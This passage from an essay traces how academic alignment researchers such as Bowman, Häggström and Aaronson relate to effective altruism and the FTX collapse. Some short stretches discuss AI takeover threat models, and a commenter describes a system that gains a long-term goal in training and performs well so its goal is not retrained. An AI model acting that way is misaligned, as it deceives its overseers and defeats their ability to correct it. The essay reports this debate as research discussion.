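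Bowman is right, then, if the risk is anywhere near as large as he says. But he is reporting the consensus of people who chose to work on preventing catastrophe, and they would hardly have done so if they thought the chance was one in a million. Outsiders have some reason to discount their figure, though they can't work out the right one from this alone.

Bowman separates the ideas of AI safety, EA and longtermism more than he separates their institutions. His lists of influential organizations include Open Philanthropy under all three, and 80,000 Hours and the FTX Future Fund under both EA and longtermism. A critic such as Gebru could accept everything he says about the logic and still cite those lists as evidence for her complaint about who pays.

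### Money, giving and the label

Bowman wrote in the founding statement that some of the group's funding came from Open Philanthropy, and he encouraged others in the field to apply there. He also recommended 80,000 Hours' introduction to AI safety work, which he described as oriented toward effective altruism. These statements appear on the same page as the denial.

It is hard to say how much money was involved. The NYU Alignment Research Group refers visitors to its members' own pages for funding details. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists two dozen recipients of awards totaling $16,604,737 in April 2022, including Bowman and his NYU colleague He He, but does not give individual amounts. Open Philanthropy also recommended $40,000 over three years, through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for a project by Bowman on data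 for alignment research.

Bowman also had other funders. On an older homepage, he thanks the National Science Foundation and Google alongside Open Philanthropy. Apple, the National Science Foundation, and Eric and Wendy Schmidt supported his work on *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of 480 language researchers.

Unlike Russell's center, Bowman's group could probably have opened without EA-linked money, though on a smaller scale. He says university labs are "mostly just labels for clusters of people" in existing departments. He had also published his concern about the large effects of future AI by October 2021, six months before the big round of awards.

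Bowman's giving ties him to the movement more closely than the grants do, because nobody was paying him to give. Posting on the EA Forum as sbowman, he described himself as "Newish to EA" and asked about the Covid tests he would need for a trip to EA Global, the movement's main conference.

He also asked there whether cheap carbon offsets might save lives about as cheaply as the best charities. He took an estimate that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide cause one death from heat this century, and offset prices between $0.33 and $1.75 a tonne. Multiplying the two gives roughly $1,500 to $7,800 per life saved. The result looked so good that he asked other users what he was missing. Effective altruists reason about charity in much the same way, and they also distrust results that look too good.

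Bowman even seems to have called himself an effective altruist. In a forum discussion of AI forecasts, he remarked in passing that one prediction was a little more aggressive than he would be "as an EA AI prof". He was writing in about spring 2022, since he described spring 2025 as three years away.

That doesn't contradict "a little, but not really". In the founding statement, Bowman imagines a reader asking what he is talking about, and answers that it isn't really EA. The reader doesn't ask whether Bowman belongs to the movement, and he doesn't say. A journalist would be wrong to quote that answer as a denial of membership, or to use the forum comment to show that Bowman's argument rests on EA's ethics.

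### Talking to academics

Bowman had practical reasons to keep the argument for concern about AI separate from effective altruism. Commenting on a proposal for more organizations to recruit established machine-learning researchers into alignment, he called the idea somewhat risky. He wrote that academics were "increasingly turned off by clumsy, arrogant presentations of the basic arguments for concern."

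He had a similar worry about a prize contest that offered a lot of money, used subjective criteria and drew its judges from the small core of AI safety researchers. He expected it to look "pretty fishy" to established researchers even if the judging was fair. He admitted that a $250,000 prize he was helping to run raised some of the same concerns. He made these complaints to insiders, who had no need to hear that he was independent of them, which is a reason to think he wasn't just performing for his colleagues at NYU.

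Bowman himself started from something language researchers already argued about. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), he argues that researchers trying to counter hype often make false claims about what language models can't do. He says this harms the field's credibility on present problems, such as biased résumé screening, and leaves people less prepared for much larger effects later. On the Alignment Forum he stated his purpose more openly, presenting the paper as an attempt to introduce language researchers to concerns about AI risk through a "slightly odd multi-step argument".

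Bowman mentions the future effects in the abstract, so he didn't hide the aim, and anyone can check whether researchers understate what models do. A reader who shares Saphra's feeling that these people are recruiting for a religion may still not like this.

Three months after FTX failed, Potts pressed Bowman on the word "alignment". Potts complained that it leaves open whom a system should be aligned with, which could as easily be wealthy people in the future as poor people now. He thought anyone who used the word inherited this problem.

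Bowman disagreed with some of that. He said researchers usually divide the work between technical alignment, which makes a system steerable by whoever instructs it, and AI governance, which deals with who that should be. He had doubts about this division, but his use of the word "alignment" doesn't commit him to any view about future people.

In the same interview, Bowman said Yudkowsky could come off as "incredibly condescending" in arguments, and that many people in AI ethics were reacting to that manner. He hoped his group would connect alignment researchers, mainstream language researchers and people working on responsible AI.

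### The move to Anthropic

Bowman's sabbatical became a long absence as he stayed at Anthropic, at first still advising research at NYU but taking no new students. By March 2025 he was leading a research division at Anthropic and still listed himself as one of the heads of the NYU group. By that November he described his leave as long-term and wrote that he had led the group "during 2022-24". According to MATS's *Sam Bowman*, a profile from a training program for alignment researchers, he leads work at Anthropic on alignment and on the welfare of AI systems.

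The university has been slower to update. On July 30, 2026, NYU (2026) announced an unrestricted gift of $25,000 from Microsoft to the group and named Bowman as one of its three leaders. His own account is probably more reliable. Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman* still gave the dates 2022–24 that September.

His move is an example of the closeness to AI companies that Williams complained about in 2026. In the founding statement, Bowman had already written that some of the labs he was recommending as employers, including Anthropic, were plausibly doing some of the most dangerous work in the field. He thought that if they were hiring people to work on safety, it was worth making sure those people succeeded.

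In November 2025, his homepage still included a sentence from the older versions: "I think you should join Giving What We Can." He didn't say there whether he considered himself an effective altruist.

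## The FTX collapse and the academics it had funded

University alignment researchers fit badly with one popular explanation for why so few people call themselves effective altruists, which is that the collapse of FTX shamed them out of it. An EA Forum post puts this idea in its title, *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma*. None of the researchers FTX funded seems to have said publicly that the collapse changed their view of the movement, and the one whose opinions are easiest to follow has since moved closer to the rationalists.

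FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. The team behind the FTX Future Fund, including MacAskill, resigned the same day and warned that the Fund would probably not honor its commitments. In their statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees they deeply regretted the "difficult, painful, and stressful position" many were in. US prosecutors accused FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research, and a jury found him guilty on all counts. He is serving 25 years in prison, according to *FTX, golden geese, and the widow's mite*, a post by a former grantee on the blog Aceso Under Glass.

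### What the Future Fund gave to universities

The Fund opened in February 2022 and hoped to spend up to $1 billion in its first year. It had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June 2022, according to the Reuters article *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023). By September, its website listed a total of US$160 million, according to The Logic, a Canadian news site.

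University alignment research got a small part of this. The Fund announced grants to at least seven academics for work on alignment or AI risk:

| Recipient | University | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lionel Levine | Cornell | $1,500,000 | Alignment theory in the mathematics department |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | $800,000 | Algorithms that learn people's underlying values |
| Sergey Levine | Berkeley | $600,000 | The risk that language models will deceive and manipulate people |
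| Olle Häggström | Chalmers, Sweden | $380,000 | Statistical arguments about existential risk, work on AI risk, outreach and policy |
| Gabriel Recchia | Cambridge | $380,000 | Training GPT-3 to find flaws in other models' arguments |
| Daniel Brown | Utah | $280,000 | Ways to verify that an AI system shares human values |
| Claudia Shi | Columbia | $100,000 | Research assistants for a doctoral student in AI safety |

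These grants come to $4.04 million, about 3 percent of what the Fund had spent by June. The Centre for Effective Altruism alone got $13.94 million.

The Fund's largest award to a university lab in this period may have been the $1.55 million it gave the Khalil Lab at Boston University to develop antibody treatments, which are unrelated to AI. It also gave $500,000 each to Oded Galor at Brown, for research on economic growth, and Guoliang Liu at Virginia Tech, for protective equipment. Bear Braumoeller at Ohio State got $388,080 to study war, Joshua Greene at Harvard got $250,000 for a quiz meant to reduce partisan hostility, and Emilio Alarcón at Ottawa got $250,000 for plastics that kill germs. Nobody seems to consider Alarcón an effective altruist because of this grant. The Fund's $160,000 for Cecil Abungu, a visiting researcher at Cambridge, was closer to the movement's interests because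 it paid for a book on longtermist currents in historical African thought.

The Fund also gave money away quickly. It gave more than 100 outsiders, whom it called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and typically approved the grants they chose within 72 hours. Häggström's grant came this way, so it shows that a regrantor liked his plans but is little evidence about his ethics.

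Howcroft calculated from the Fund's announcements that university-linked projects had received more than $13 million. The fourteen awards above total about $7.6 million. Adding a grant of nearly $500,000 to the University of Toronto and one of $158,000 to a Cambridge student makes about $8.3 million, nearly two-thirds of Howcroft's figure. The rest is plausible, since Howcroft counted at least 20 researchers with grants of more than $100,000 each, but the total partly depends on what counts as university-linked. For example, the Fund gave $1.2 million to SecureBio to hire staff for the pandemic work of Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, and one could reasonably include or exclude that grant. The universities may also have received less than $13 million, because the Fund may not have paid everything it announced.

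### Lost grants and returned money

Korbinian Kettnaker, the Cambridge student, began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science in October 2022, relying on the Fund for tuition of about £27,000 a year and a stipend of £18,000. He had not received the money when FTX failed, and he never did. His college gave him until January 31 to find another funder. He couldn't, and he left the next day, having asked the university to hold his place for the rest of the academic year.

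People who had already received their grants worried instead about having to return them. Under US bankruptcy law, a court can order the return of payments made in the 90 days before a filing. In February 2023 FTX asked recipients of its payments to return them by the end of the month and threatened legal action, though it did not mention the Future Fund. One American student told Howcroft about trying to return more than $150,000. About a dozen recipients had contacted the lawyer Mark Felger, who said that none he had spoken to had received a formal demand and that many would "sit tight for now".

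Most grantees who waited can probably no longer be sued. The EA Forum post *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* reports that the deadline for suing grantees passed in November 2024 and that the estate apparently did not extend it. The estate could still pursue anyone it had already sued, or who had signed an agreement to suspend the deadline. Grantees outside the United States might also face longer time limits. A commenter in New Zealand expected to wait six years to be certain, but doubted that the estate's lawyers would bother with a small grant. Another commenter with a small grant had given all of it to poverty charities once the deadline passed.

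The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, decided early to return its FTX grant. Its *Funding from FTX* (2022) argued that the $1.25 million "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. The center said the decision was easy because it hadn't spent most of the money and other supporters were willing to fill the gap. It thought the moral question was harder for groups that had spent their grants on projects they would not otherwise have started. In a 2024 update, the center reported that it had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative costs.

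The center had also said it might reconsider if customers unexpectedly got their money back. By May 2024, repayment looked likely. Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024) quotes a *New York Times* report that some of the recovered money came from FTX's 2021 investment of $500 million in Anthropic. The estate had sold about two-thirds of its stake in the AI company, which effective altruists had helped to staff, for $884 million. But customers would get back roughly what their accounts had held in November 2022, without most of the later rise in the price of bitcoin.

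The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the nonprofit that had supported Russell's center and Bowman's project, returned all its FTX money under a settlement, it announced on the EA Forum. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, also settled. Its British and American arms together paid the FTX estate $26.8 million, the total they had received from FTX in 2022, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate*.

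The universities were less forthcoming. Cornell, Princeton, Brown and Cambridge did not answer Reuters. When The Logic first asked three Canadian universities (Toronto, Ottawa and Western), none said it planned to return FTX money, and Ottawa would not say whether it had received any. Toronto later prepared to return its grant, which was for a platform that collects academics' forecasts. Stanford said in September 2023 that it would return all its FTX gifts, which were unrelated to alignment and allegedly totaled $5.5 million, according to Fortune (2023).

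The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks, had received more than any of the academics. In October 2023 the estate asked a Delaware court for permission to subpoena the nonprofit over at least $6.5 million (Bloomberg Law, *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information*, 2023). FTX had made the payments between May and September 2022, so the estate was looking back well beyond 90 days. The estate said the nonprofit had not responded to its requests for a voluntary accounting, though the two had spoken by phone in August and exchanged emails in October (crypto.news, *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*). The estate was seeking information and did not accuse the nonprofit of wrongdoing. It is unclear how the inquiry ended or whether the nonprofit repaid anything.

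Our World in Data avoided the problem by turning the Fund down. Its founder, the academic Max Roser, told Fortune (2022) that it had applied for a grant and received an offer, which its trustees rejected after due diligence and other checks.

### Condemning the fraud, keeping the label

An academic could respond to the collapse by condemning the fraud, returning the money, dropping the label or leaving the research topic. None of these responses implies the others, though people often treat them all as distancing. The Alignment Research Center returned its grant because it thought the money belonged to other people, and doing so was not a rejection of effective altruism.

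The clearest condemnation by an academic came from MacAskill, a philosopher and not an alignment researcher. He wrote on Twitter of his "utter rage" at Bankman-Fried and his "self-hatred" for having believed him. He also said that anyone who had committed such a fraud had abandoned the principles of effective altruism. He was defending the movement by condemning its most famous donor, so condemning Bankman-Fried doesn't show that an academic had left the movement.

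Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who had begun working on AI safety, also wrote about the collapse within days, in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the geometry of conscience*. He had never met Bankman-Fried, but said he had been thinking of entering an essay competition run by the Future Fund. He wrote that effective altruists had largely reoriented themselves around Bankman-Fried's promise to give his fortune away, and that this was "all now up in smoke". *The Tragedy of SBF* recounts how Adam Yedidia, one of Aaronson's former students at MIT, testified at the trial about confronting Bankman-Fried over $8 billion in missing deposits.

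None of the seven academics in the table seems to have publicly condemned the fraud or announced a return of the money, though they may have done either in private. At least until the November 2024 deadline, they also had a good legal reason to keep quiet, because saying the money was tainted might have helped the FTX estate recover it. Even after that deadline, the forum post about it urged readers to assume that FTX's lawyers would see their comments.

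No academic seems to have publicly dropped the effective-altruist label because of FTX either, but it isn't clear that any of the seven had publicly accepted it. Hendrycks has told the press that he isn't a member of the movement, which is not the same as saying he left it.

No academic appears to have left alignment research in protest. Kettnaker left Cambridge because he couldn't pay his fees. His case shows how dependent a student can be on one donor, but it isn't evidence of what he thought of effective altruism.

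### Häggström before and after

Häggström is the easiest of the funded academics to follow because he blogs. He is a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, and he wrote about AI risk in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, six years before the Future Fund existed.

Eighteen days after the bankruptcy, Häggström (2022), in *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, warmly recommended a lecture that Aaronson had given to an effective-altruism group in Austin. He named the host and spelled out the abbreviation "EA" for his readers. He could have left the host out if he had wanted to hide a connection to the movement. He didn't mention FTX or his grant, and seems not to have discussed either in public since. It is unclear whether the $380,000 reached Chalmers, or whether anyone returned it.

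In the long argument that followed in the comments, an anonymous reader complained that alignment researchers ignored objections drawn from the philosopher Karl Popper. On January 6, 2023, Häggström replied that until one such critic learned the subject properly, "we have better things to do". When the reader took this as the whole community's attitude, Häggström objected that he was not "particularly representative" of it. He was willing to say "we" about alignment researchers, but he did not want anyone to judge the others by what he said. Critics of effective altruism often make the same mistake of judging a community by one member.

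The reader also told Häggström to judge arguments by their merits and not by their source, but he disagreed. If an argument looks confused, he wrote, it helps to know whether the author is someone like Aaronson, the mathematician Terence Tao or Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, because with such an author the confusion is more likely to be one's own. This is a sensible way to decide what to spend time on. But a hostile reader might use the same rule to skip anything by an effective altruist, and the rule works only if the reader's opinion of the author is accurate.

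His later statements don't suggest a retreat. In June 2024, Häggström (2024) still called Yudkowsky the "brilliant pioneer" who had almost single-handedly created the field. On his LessWrong profile, he writes that he had read the forum without taking part since 2009 and was becoming more active in 2025, to celebrate having "finally converted from academic scientism to rationality". He is probably half joking. Still, he chose to associate himself more closely with the rationalists three years after FTX failed, although that doesn't make him an effective altruist.

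Häggström's concern about AI did change. In a comment on LessWrong, he says it used to have a large "utopian component", meaning a concern for what humanity might become. He now worries mainly about whether he, his loved ones and the other eight billion people alive today will survive into the 2030s and 2040s. The reason he gives is that he now expects powerful AI much sooner, not that FTX put him off longtermism.

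### Did FTX cause the distance?

If FTX's collapse drove academics away from effective altruism, some who spoke well of the movement before November 2022 should have become less favorable soon afterward. The change should have been largest among those who took the Fund's money, since they had the most to be embarrassed about.

Three academics have said enough publicly for a rough comparison of their positions before and after FTX failed, and none fits the pattern of distancing themselves after the collapse. Häggström moved closer to the rationalists, as did Aaronson, who had earlier kept his distance from them. Bowman had probably already written "a little, but not really" when FTX failed, and three years later his homepage still told visitors to join Giving What We Can. Russell can't be included in the comparison because he seems to have made no statement about the label before or after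 the collapse.

This sample is tiny and biased, because people who write freely about their allegiances are probably less afraid of embarrassment than most professors. Someone who quietly stopped going to EA conferences in 2023 would have left no public statements to compare. The FTX collapse may have pushed some academics away without their saying so, but the public statements give little reason to think it pushed many away.

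Even if professors clearly changed how they talked about effective altruism in 2023, the change would be hard to attribute to FTX, because OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days after the bankruptcy filing. Within months, professors who wanted to discuss dangerous AI could point to a program their students were using, and no longer needed to rely on the movement's arguments or audience. Some may have stopped mentioning effective altruism for that reason.

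ChatGPT also brought new people into the field, and two widely publicized open letters on AI risk followed in the spring of 2023. Newcomers can change a field's average attitude even if nobody already in it changes their mind. Suppose that 6 of 10 alignment professors accept the label in 2022, and that 20 more join the next year, of whom 2 accept it. The share falls from 60 percent to 27 percent. A reporter who interviewed professors in both years might well conclude that the FTX collapse had made them reject the label. One would have to ask the same people in both years to know whether they had changed their minds.

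Academics also had reasons to keep their distance long before FTX collapsed. Steinhardt's critique of effective altruism and Russell's account of his colleagues' distaste for the subject both date from 2014. Bowman's guide, which argues that one can work on AI safety without being an effective altruist, came out while Bankman-Fried was still one of the movement's most admired donors. The collapse gave people who already disliked the movement a much better reason to say so, and it may have made others less willing to defend it.

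## Scott Aaronson at the University of Texas: from arm's length to joining the rationalists

Scott Aaronson moved closer to the alignment movement after FTX collapsed, though embarrassment might have pushed him away. A quantum-computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, he had known the rationalists since about 2006 but had not counted himself as one. In 2025 he accepted a large grant from Open Philanthropy and, about two months later, announced that he was a rationalist. He said his deepest reason for holding back had been fear of what other people would think. He seems never to have called himself an effective altruist.

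### A lecture to the effective-altruism club

In mid-November 2022, days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Aaronson spoke about AI safety to his university's effective-altruism club. He was five months into a leave at OpenAI, which wanted to know what theoretical computer science could do for AI safety. His edited transcript, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), begins with FTX's collapse, which he called a calamity for the movement. He said he felt terrible for FTX's customers and for the projects that had lost their funding.

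Aaronson told the students that he had always kept the alignment movement "at arm's length". He asked what anyone wanted him to do if a superintelligent machine might decide to kill everyone and we would be as helpless against it as chimpanzees are against us. He said that effective altruists, like the club's members, look for problems that are tractable as well as big, and he hadn't been convinced that this one was.

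Aaronson thinks a science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory, because researchers need something outside themselves that can reveal their mistakes. Quantum computing had a theory long before it had interesting machines. In a 2023 interview, he told the podcast host Daniel Filan that deep learning has plenty of data but almost no theory of why it works. Alignment research had neither experiments nor a theory, and he warned the club that a field in that position risks "cult-like dynamics", with people working on whatever its leaders consider important.

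Aaronson told Filan that the movement's emphasis on secrecy also kept him at a distance. He disliked the idea of a rational elite having to get AI right without publishing its progress. He said that secrecy lets wrong assumptions fester and that the public would not accept a secret club making such decisions.

By 2022 Aaronson thought the field had met half of his rule, because researchers could now experiment on systems such as GPT-3. One of his examples came from a team that included Steinhardt, who had criticized effective altruism from the inside in 2014. A language model shown a string of false answers continues the pattern and gives more of them. The team found that the model's inner layers still represented the true answer, which the output then overrode. Aaronson cautioned that this "truth" might only be what the training data treated as true, but he found the result exciting because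 it came from an experiment.

Yudkowsky had spent decades urging people to work on AI alignment but now thought humanity was almost certainly doomed, while Aaronson thought the research was just becoming worthwhile.

Aaronson's rule is about what scientists can usefully work on, so in 2006 he could have accepted everything Yudkowsky said about the danger of AI and still stayed away. He told Filan, however, that he had neither wholeheartedly endorsed the movement's worldview nor dismissed it. His distance was therefore never good evidence that he thought the movement was wrong about AI.

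### Blame by resemblance

Aaronson expected people to hold FTX against him. He and Bankman-Fried had both been nerdy children in middle-class Jewish families, had gone to the same summer math camp, and knew many of the same people. In his post about FTX's collapse, Aaronson wrote that critics had spent eight years condemning him for things he had not done, because people who seemed similar to him might do them. He refused to accept blame on that basis and resolved not to blame others that way. If Bankman-Fried had gambled with customers' deposits and lied about it, Aaronson condemned him "utterly", but he still thought it very good to make billions honestly and give them away.

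Aaronson did disagree with how Bankman-Fried reasoned about risk. Offered either $1 billion for certain or a 50 percent chance of $15 billion and otherwise nothing, someone who values every dollar equally takes the gamble, because it is worth $7.5 billion on average. Someone who values money logarithmically, so that each doubling counts the same, refuses it, because losing everything is infinitely bad on that scale. Aaronson would have urged Bankman-Fried to adopt the second attitude, or at least something closer to it, and an effective altruist could agree with him.

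When a commenter compared Bankman-Fried to the organizer of the Fyre Festival, a notoriously mismanaged luxury event, Aaronson replied that the comparison would "let me and my friends off too easily". He argued that Bankman-Fried's commitment to effective altruism had been genuine.

### Orthodox and Reform

People who dislike AI alignment often call it a religion, complete with prophets and an end of the world. Aaronson, in *Reform AI Alignment*, posted on November 20, 2022, granted that there was some truth in this, but answered that technology keeps advancing whether or not anyone believes in it. Then he extended the joke. If alignment was a religion, it was now big enough to have a Reform branch, like Judaism, alongside the Orthodox branch of Yudkowsky and his institute. He put himself in the Reform branch and listed eight differences:

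| Subject | Orthodox, as Aaronson described it | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | An AI with its own goals deceives people, then destroys them | Possible, but people using AI as a weapon are at least as worrying, and will be dangerous sooner |
| Speed | An AI could go from seemingly harmless to lethal in hours or days | A slow train wreck that informed people see coming decades ahead |
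| Power of intelligence | A superintelligence could work out how to seize whatever it needs | It would also need electricity, machinery and probably human allies |
| Other world problems | They matter only as they affect a few elite engineers | War, climate and AI all affect one another |
| Today's AI systems | Of limited interest | One of the only ways to learn which safety ideas work |
| Mainstream science | Too slow, so its norms must go | The field needs mainstream scientists on board |
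| The public | Outreach has limited value | Winning broad support is close to a moral duty |
| Drastic action | Someone may need to stop dangerous AI by a "pivotal act", such as worldwide surveillance | Such an act might cause the disaster |

Much of this follows from the views he had already given. He thought a science needs feedback, which is a reason to study today's systems, and he distrusted secrecy, which is a reason to involve the public. None of the eight differences concerns charity, impartiality or future generations, so an effective altruist could belong to either branch.

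Aaronson wrote that, as far as he could tell, Reform included a large fraction of the AI safety researchers in universities and companies. He gave no figures, and he had worked in the field for less than six months. If he was right, critics who treat Yudkowsky's views as the whole field's doctrine are describing only part of it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who sided with the Orthodox, replied point by point in the comments. He thought Aaronson had four of the differences basically right, if a bit lopsided, and defended the Orthodox view of them. He guessed that people would be able to destroy the world with AI perhaps a year before AI could deceive and plan on its own, and that there was about a 5 percent chance they would do it in that year. He thought the risk from misaligned AI was much higher.

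Kokotajlo called the other four differences unfair. He said that even Yudkowsky often talked about AI taking six months to become dangerous, not hours or days. The Orthodox would love to have the support of mainstream scientists, but doubted that they would act in time. They knew that a pivotal act could backfire, but thought that without one somebody would eventually build a misaligned AI anyway. He agreed that an AI would need electricity and allies, and thought the real disagreement was over how hard it would be for an AI to get them.

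On LessWrong, one reader complained that the labels were good only for dividing people into tribes. Another thought they hid an older and more useful division, between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a former student of Aaronson's. A commenter on Aaronson's blog pointed out that many people who don't think we are doomed are still wary of public campaigns, so they fit neither branch.

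These objections are mostly right. Aaronson gave his own side the more sensible position in nearly every contrast, and Kokotajlo showed that Aaronson's description of the other side was partly a caricature. Still, even a crude division is more accurate than treating everyone who worries about AI as one movement with the same beliefs, as outsiders often do.

### A second Reform essay

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, reached similar views and published them with Ben Edelman at almost the same time, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They placed themselves in Aaronson's Reform camp. They expected AI to outdo people in many technical and creative fields and took its misuse seriously, but they doubted that it would take control from us.

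Barak and Edelman think the contest would be between an AI that makes its own long-term plans and people equipped with powerful AI tools that have only short-term goals, such as writing a program, rather than between people and machines, as is usually assumed. They imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. The second would have a decisive advantage only if extra intelligence keeps improving long-range strategy. They doubt that it does, because the world is chaotic, and beyond some horizon even a brilliant forecaster does no better than someone using a rule of thumb.

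They cite tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. Men who went on to run large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above. So the people who set long-term strategy are not the ones with the highest scores. This is weak evidence about machines, since the differences among Swedish men are presumably tiny compared with the gap between humans and AI that the Orthodox fear.

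A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* raised a more serious problem. A system might acquire a long-term goal during training, then perform well so that further training wouldn't change the goal. Its developers might think they had built a tool with only short-term goals, and the safeguard that Barak and Edelman rely on would fail without anyone noticing.

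When they posted the essay on LessWrong, Barak and Edelman warned readers that its style was different. Aaronson joked that within six months Barak would be living in a rationalist group house in Oakland. By Ahmed and colleagues' standard, posting there would make the two at least partly members of the AI safety community, although they posted the essay to disagree with a central belief of many LessWrong readers.

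### The grant

In April 2025, Aaronson announced in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* that he had received a large grant from "the wonderful Open Philanthropy". Good Ventures lists it as $1,650,000 over three years for research on AI safety and computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are for computers to solve. Aaronson planned to hire students and postdoctoral researchers, and to run a "consulting shop" where anyone in alignment could bring theoretical problems.

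Aaronson still hoped for public money for his quantum research, but wasn't sure he would get it. In the same post, he cited a report that the National Science Foundation had just halved its graduate fellowships, and he wondered whether the agency would survive in more than a greatly reduced form.

One of the problems his group studies came from Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that returned its FTX grant. The problem involves a neural network that takes 2n bits as input and outputs n numbers. An input is disastrous if all n numbers are negative. In a random network, each number is negative about half the time, so roughly one input in 2ⁿ is disastrous. Since there are 2²ⁿ possible inputs, about 2ⁿ of them should be disastrous, or about a thousand in a million when n = 10.

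A network with no disastrous inputs would be a remarkable coincidence. Christiano conjectures that for every such network, there is evidence a computer could check efficiently that shows, with 99 percent confidence, that the network isn't merely random. If he is right, we could hope to verify that a network is safe by examining its insides, without trying every input. Aaronson was skeptical in *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk he posted in December 2025, because he suspected that such a network would usually be safe for some totally inscrutable reason. He and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, had worked out for which kinds of network the question makes sense, and people can work on it without having a view about charity or future people.

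In the same talk he admitted that after several years he had no systematic answer to what theorists could do for alignment. Progress had been almost entirely experimental, and the fear was that methods supported only by experiments would fail against a superintelligence. In 2022 he had been glad that the field had experiments at all, but by 2025 he was worried that it still lacked theory, the other half of his rule.

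### Taking the label

*Guess I'm A Rationalist Now*, which Aaronson wrote in June 2025, describes his visit a week earlier to LessOnline, a rationalist blogging conference in Berkeley. He told the blogger Scott Alexander that, after years of being coy, he was ready to become a rationalist, and asked if there was an initiation ritual. Alexander replied that Aaronson had been initiated two decades earlier without realizing it.

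Aaronson gave four reasons for having waited. The first was that the rationalists had seemed inexplicably obsessed with AI when there were so many other dangers. He had since withdrawn that objection because of events, and now thought that, if anything, they had underestimated how soon the change would come.

Aaronson had also felt out of place among the rationalists. He was a married, middle-aged professor with two children, and he thought of them as people in their twenties who lived in group houses and worked for organizations they had started. By 2025 many of them had married or had children, and he enjoyed watching the toddlers at the conference.

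Aaronson's third reason for keeping the rationalists at arm's length was that they gave off some of the "vibes of a cult", with Yudkowsky as the guru. At LessOnline he saw people argue with Yudkowsky as they would with anyone else. But a few days at a conference is a weak test, especially for a well-known guest who was enjoying himself. His 2022 warning to the Austin club was more substantial, because it was about a field that had no way to find out its leaders were wrong.

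Aaronson's deepest reason for keeping his distance was fear that people whose approval he craved, including his academic colleagues, would sneer at him. For years he tried and failed to find an explanation of the rationalist community's appeal so reasonable that it would silence them. He says he stopped caring only after years of psychological struggle and after his place in the world became more secure.

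Aaronson wrote that taking the rationalist label changed none of his beliefs. He was still an academic, a Democratic voter and a liberal Zionist. After joining, he first argued with other rationalists about whether free will and consciousness might depend on physical details that no digital computer can copy.

Only the first of the four reasons is about whether the rationalists were right, and he had given up that objection by the time he joined. For some years, he apparently agreed with them on most things but refused the name because he would lose respect by accepting it. If other professors do the same, their refusals are very weak evidence of what they believe. Suppose that five of ten professors privately agree with a movement, and four of those five decline its label for fear of ridicule. The five who disagree also decline, so four of the nine who decline agree with the movement. A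 professor's refusal then lowers the chance that she agrees only from 50 to 44 percent. Accepting an unpopular label is much better evidence, because there is little reason to do it insincerely.

The ridicule was also less of a risk for Aaronson than for most people, because he has tenure and belongs to the National Academy of Sciences. The risk is greater for a doctoral student who is about to look for a job.

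In the post, Aaronson took the rationalist label but not the effective-altruist one, and he has apparently never said why. At the Austin lecture he spoke as a guest, twice reminding club members of what they, as effective altruists, "all know". After FTX failed, he said that as a teenager he had considered earning money to give away, but had decided against it partly because he was "selfish" and preferred research, teaching and a family. That explains why he didn't follow Bankman-Fried's path, but not why he hasn't taken the label, since many effective altruists haven't followed that path either.

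Open Philanthropy's grant probably did not buy his opinions, since he had published most of them more than two years before he announced it. He was on leave at OpenAI when he published them, and OpenAI had its own interests, but it had approached him because its staff read his blog. The grant may still have made it easier for him to call himself a rationalist. He expected it to put him in regular contact with other alignment researchers, and he used LessOnline partly for research meetings. But if he had wanted to please a funder associated with effective altruism, he would more likely have called himself an effective altruist.

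### Aaronson in 2026

Since then he has become more involved. In February 2026 Aaronson (2026) hosted a talk at the university by Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. By March he was on the advisory board of a planned journal with philanthropic funding, whose managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, hope to bring academic peer review to theoretical alignment research. The plan, announced in *An Alignment Journal*, is close to what he called for in 2022, when he wrote that the field needed mainstream science on board. A reader of the LessWrong version of the announcement said that it seemed to assume that forum's worldview. One of the organizers replied that this was just how they tended to talk, and promised more conventional wording.

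In June, after commenters had called him a shill for AI companies, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *On hope* that he had watched friend after friend grow rich from startup equity but had "scrupulously abstained", mainly to protect his neutrality as a commentator. By that standard his grant also deserves some scrutiny, though it is a smaller temptation than equity. The money went to his university for research, and he named the funder when he announced the grant and again in his December talk.

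On August 22, Aaronson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that Anthropic was now marking its models' text with a descendant of a scheme he had proposed in 2022 as part of his work at OpenAI. The scheme replaces some of the randomness in a model's choice of words with a hidden pattern that someone with the key can later detect. Colleagues in alignment had sometimes told him that they cared about stopping a superintelligence, not about catching students who cheat.

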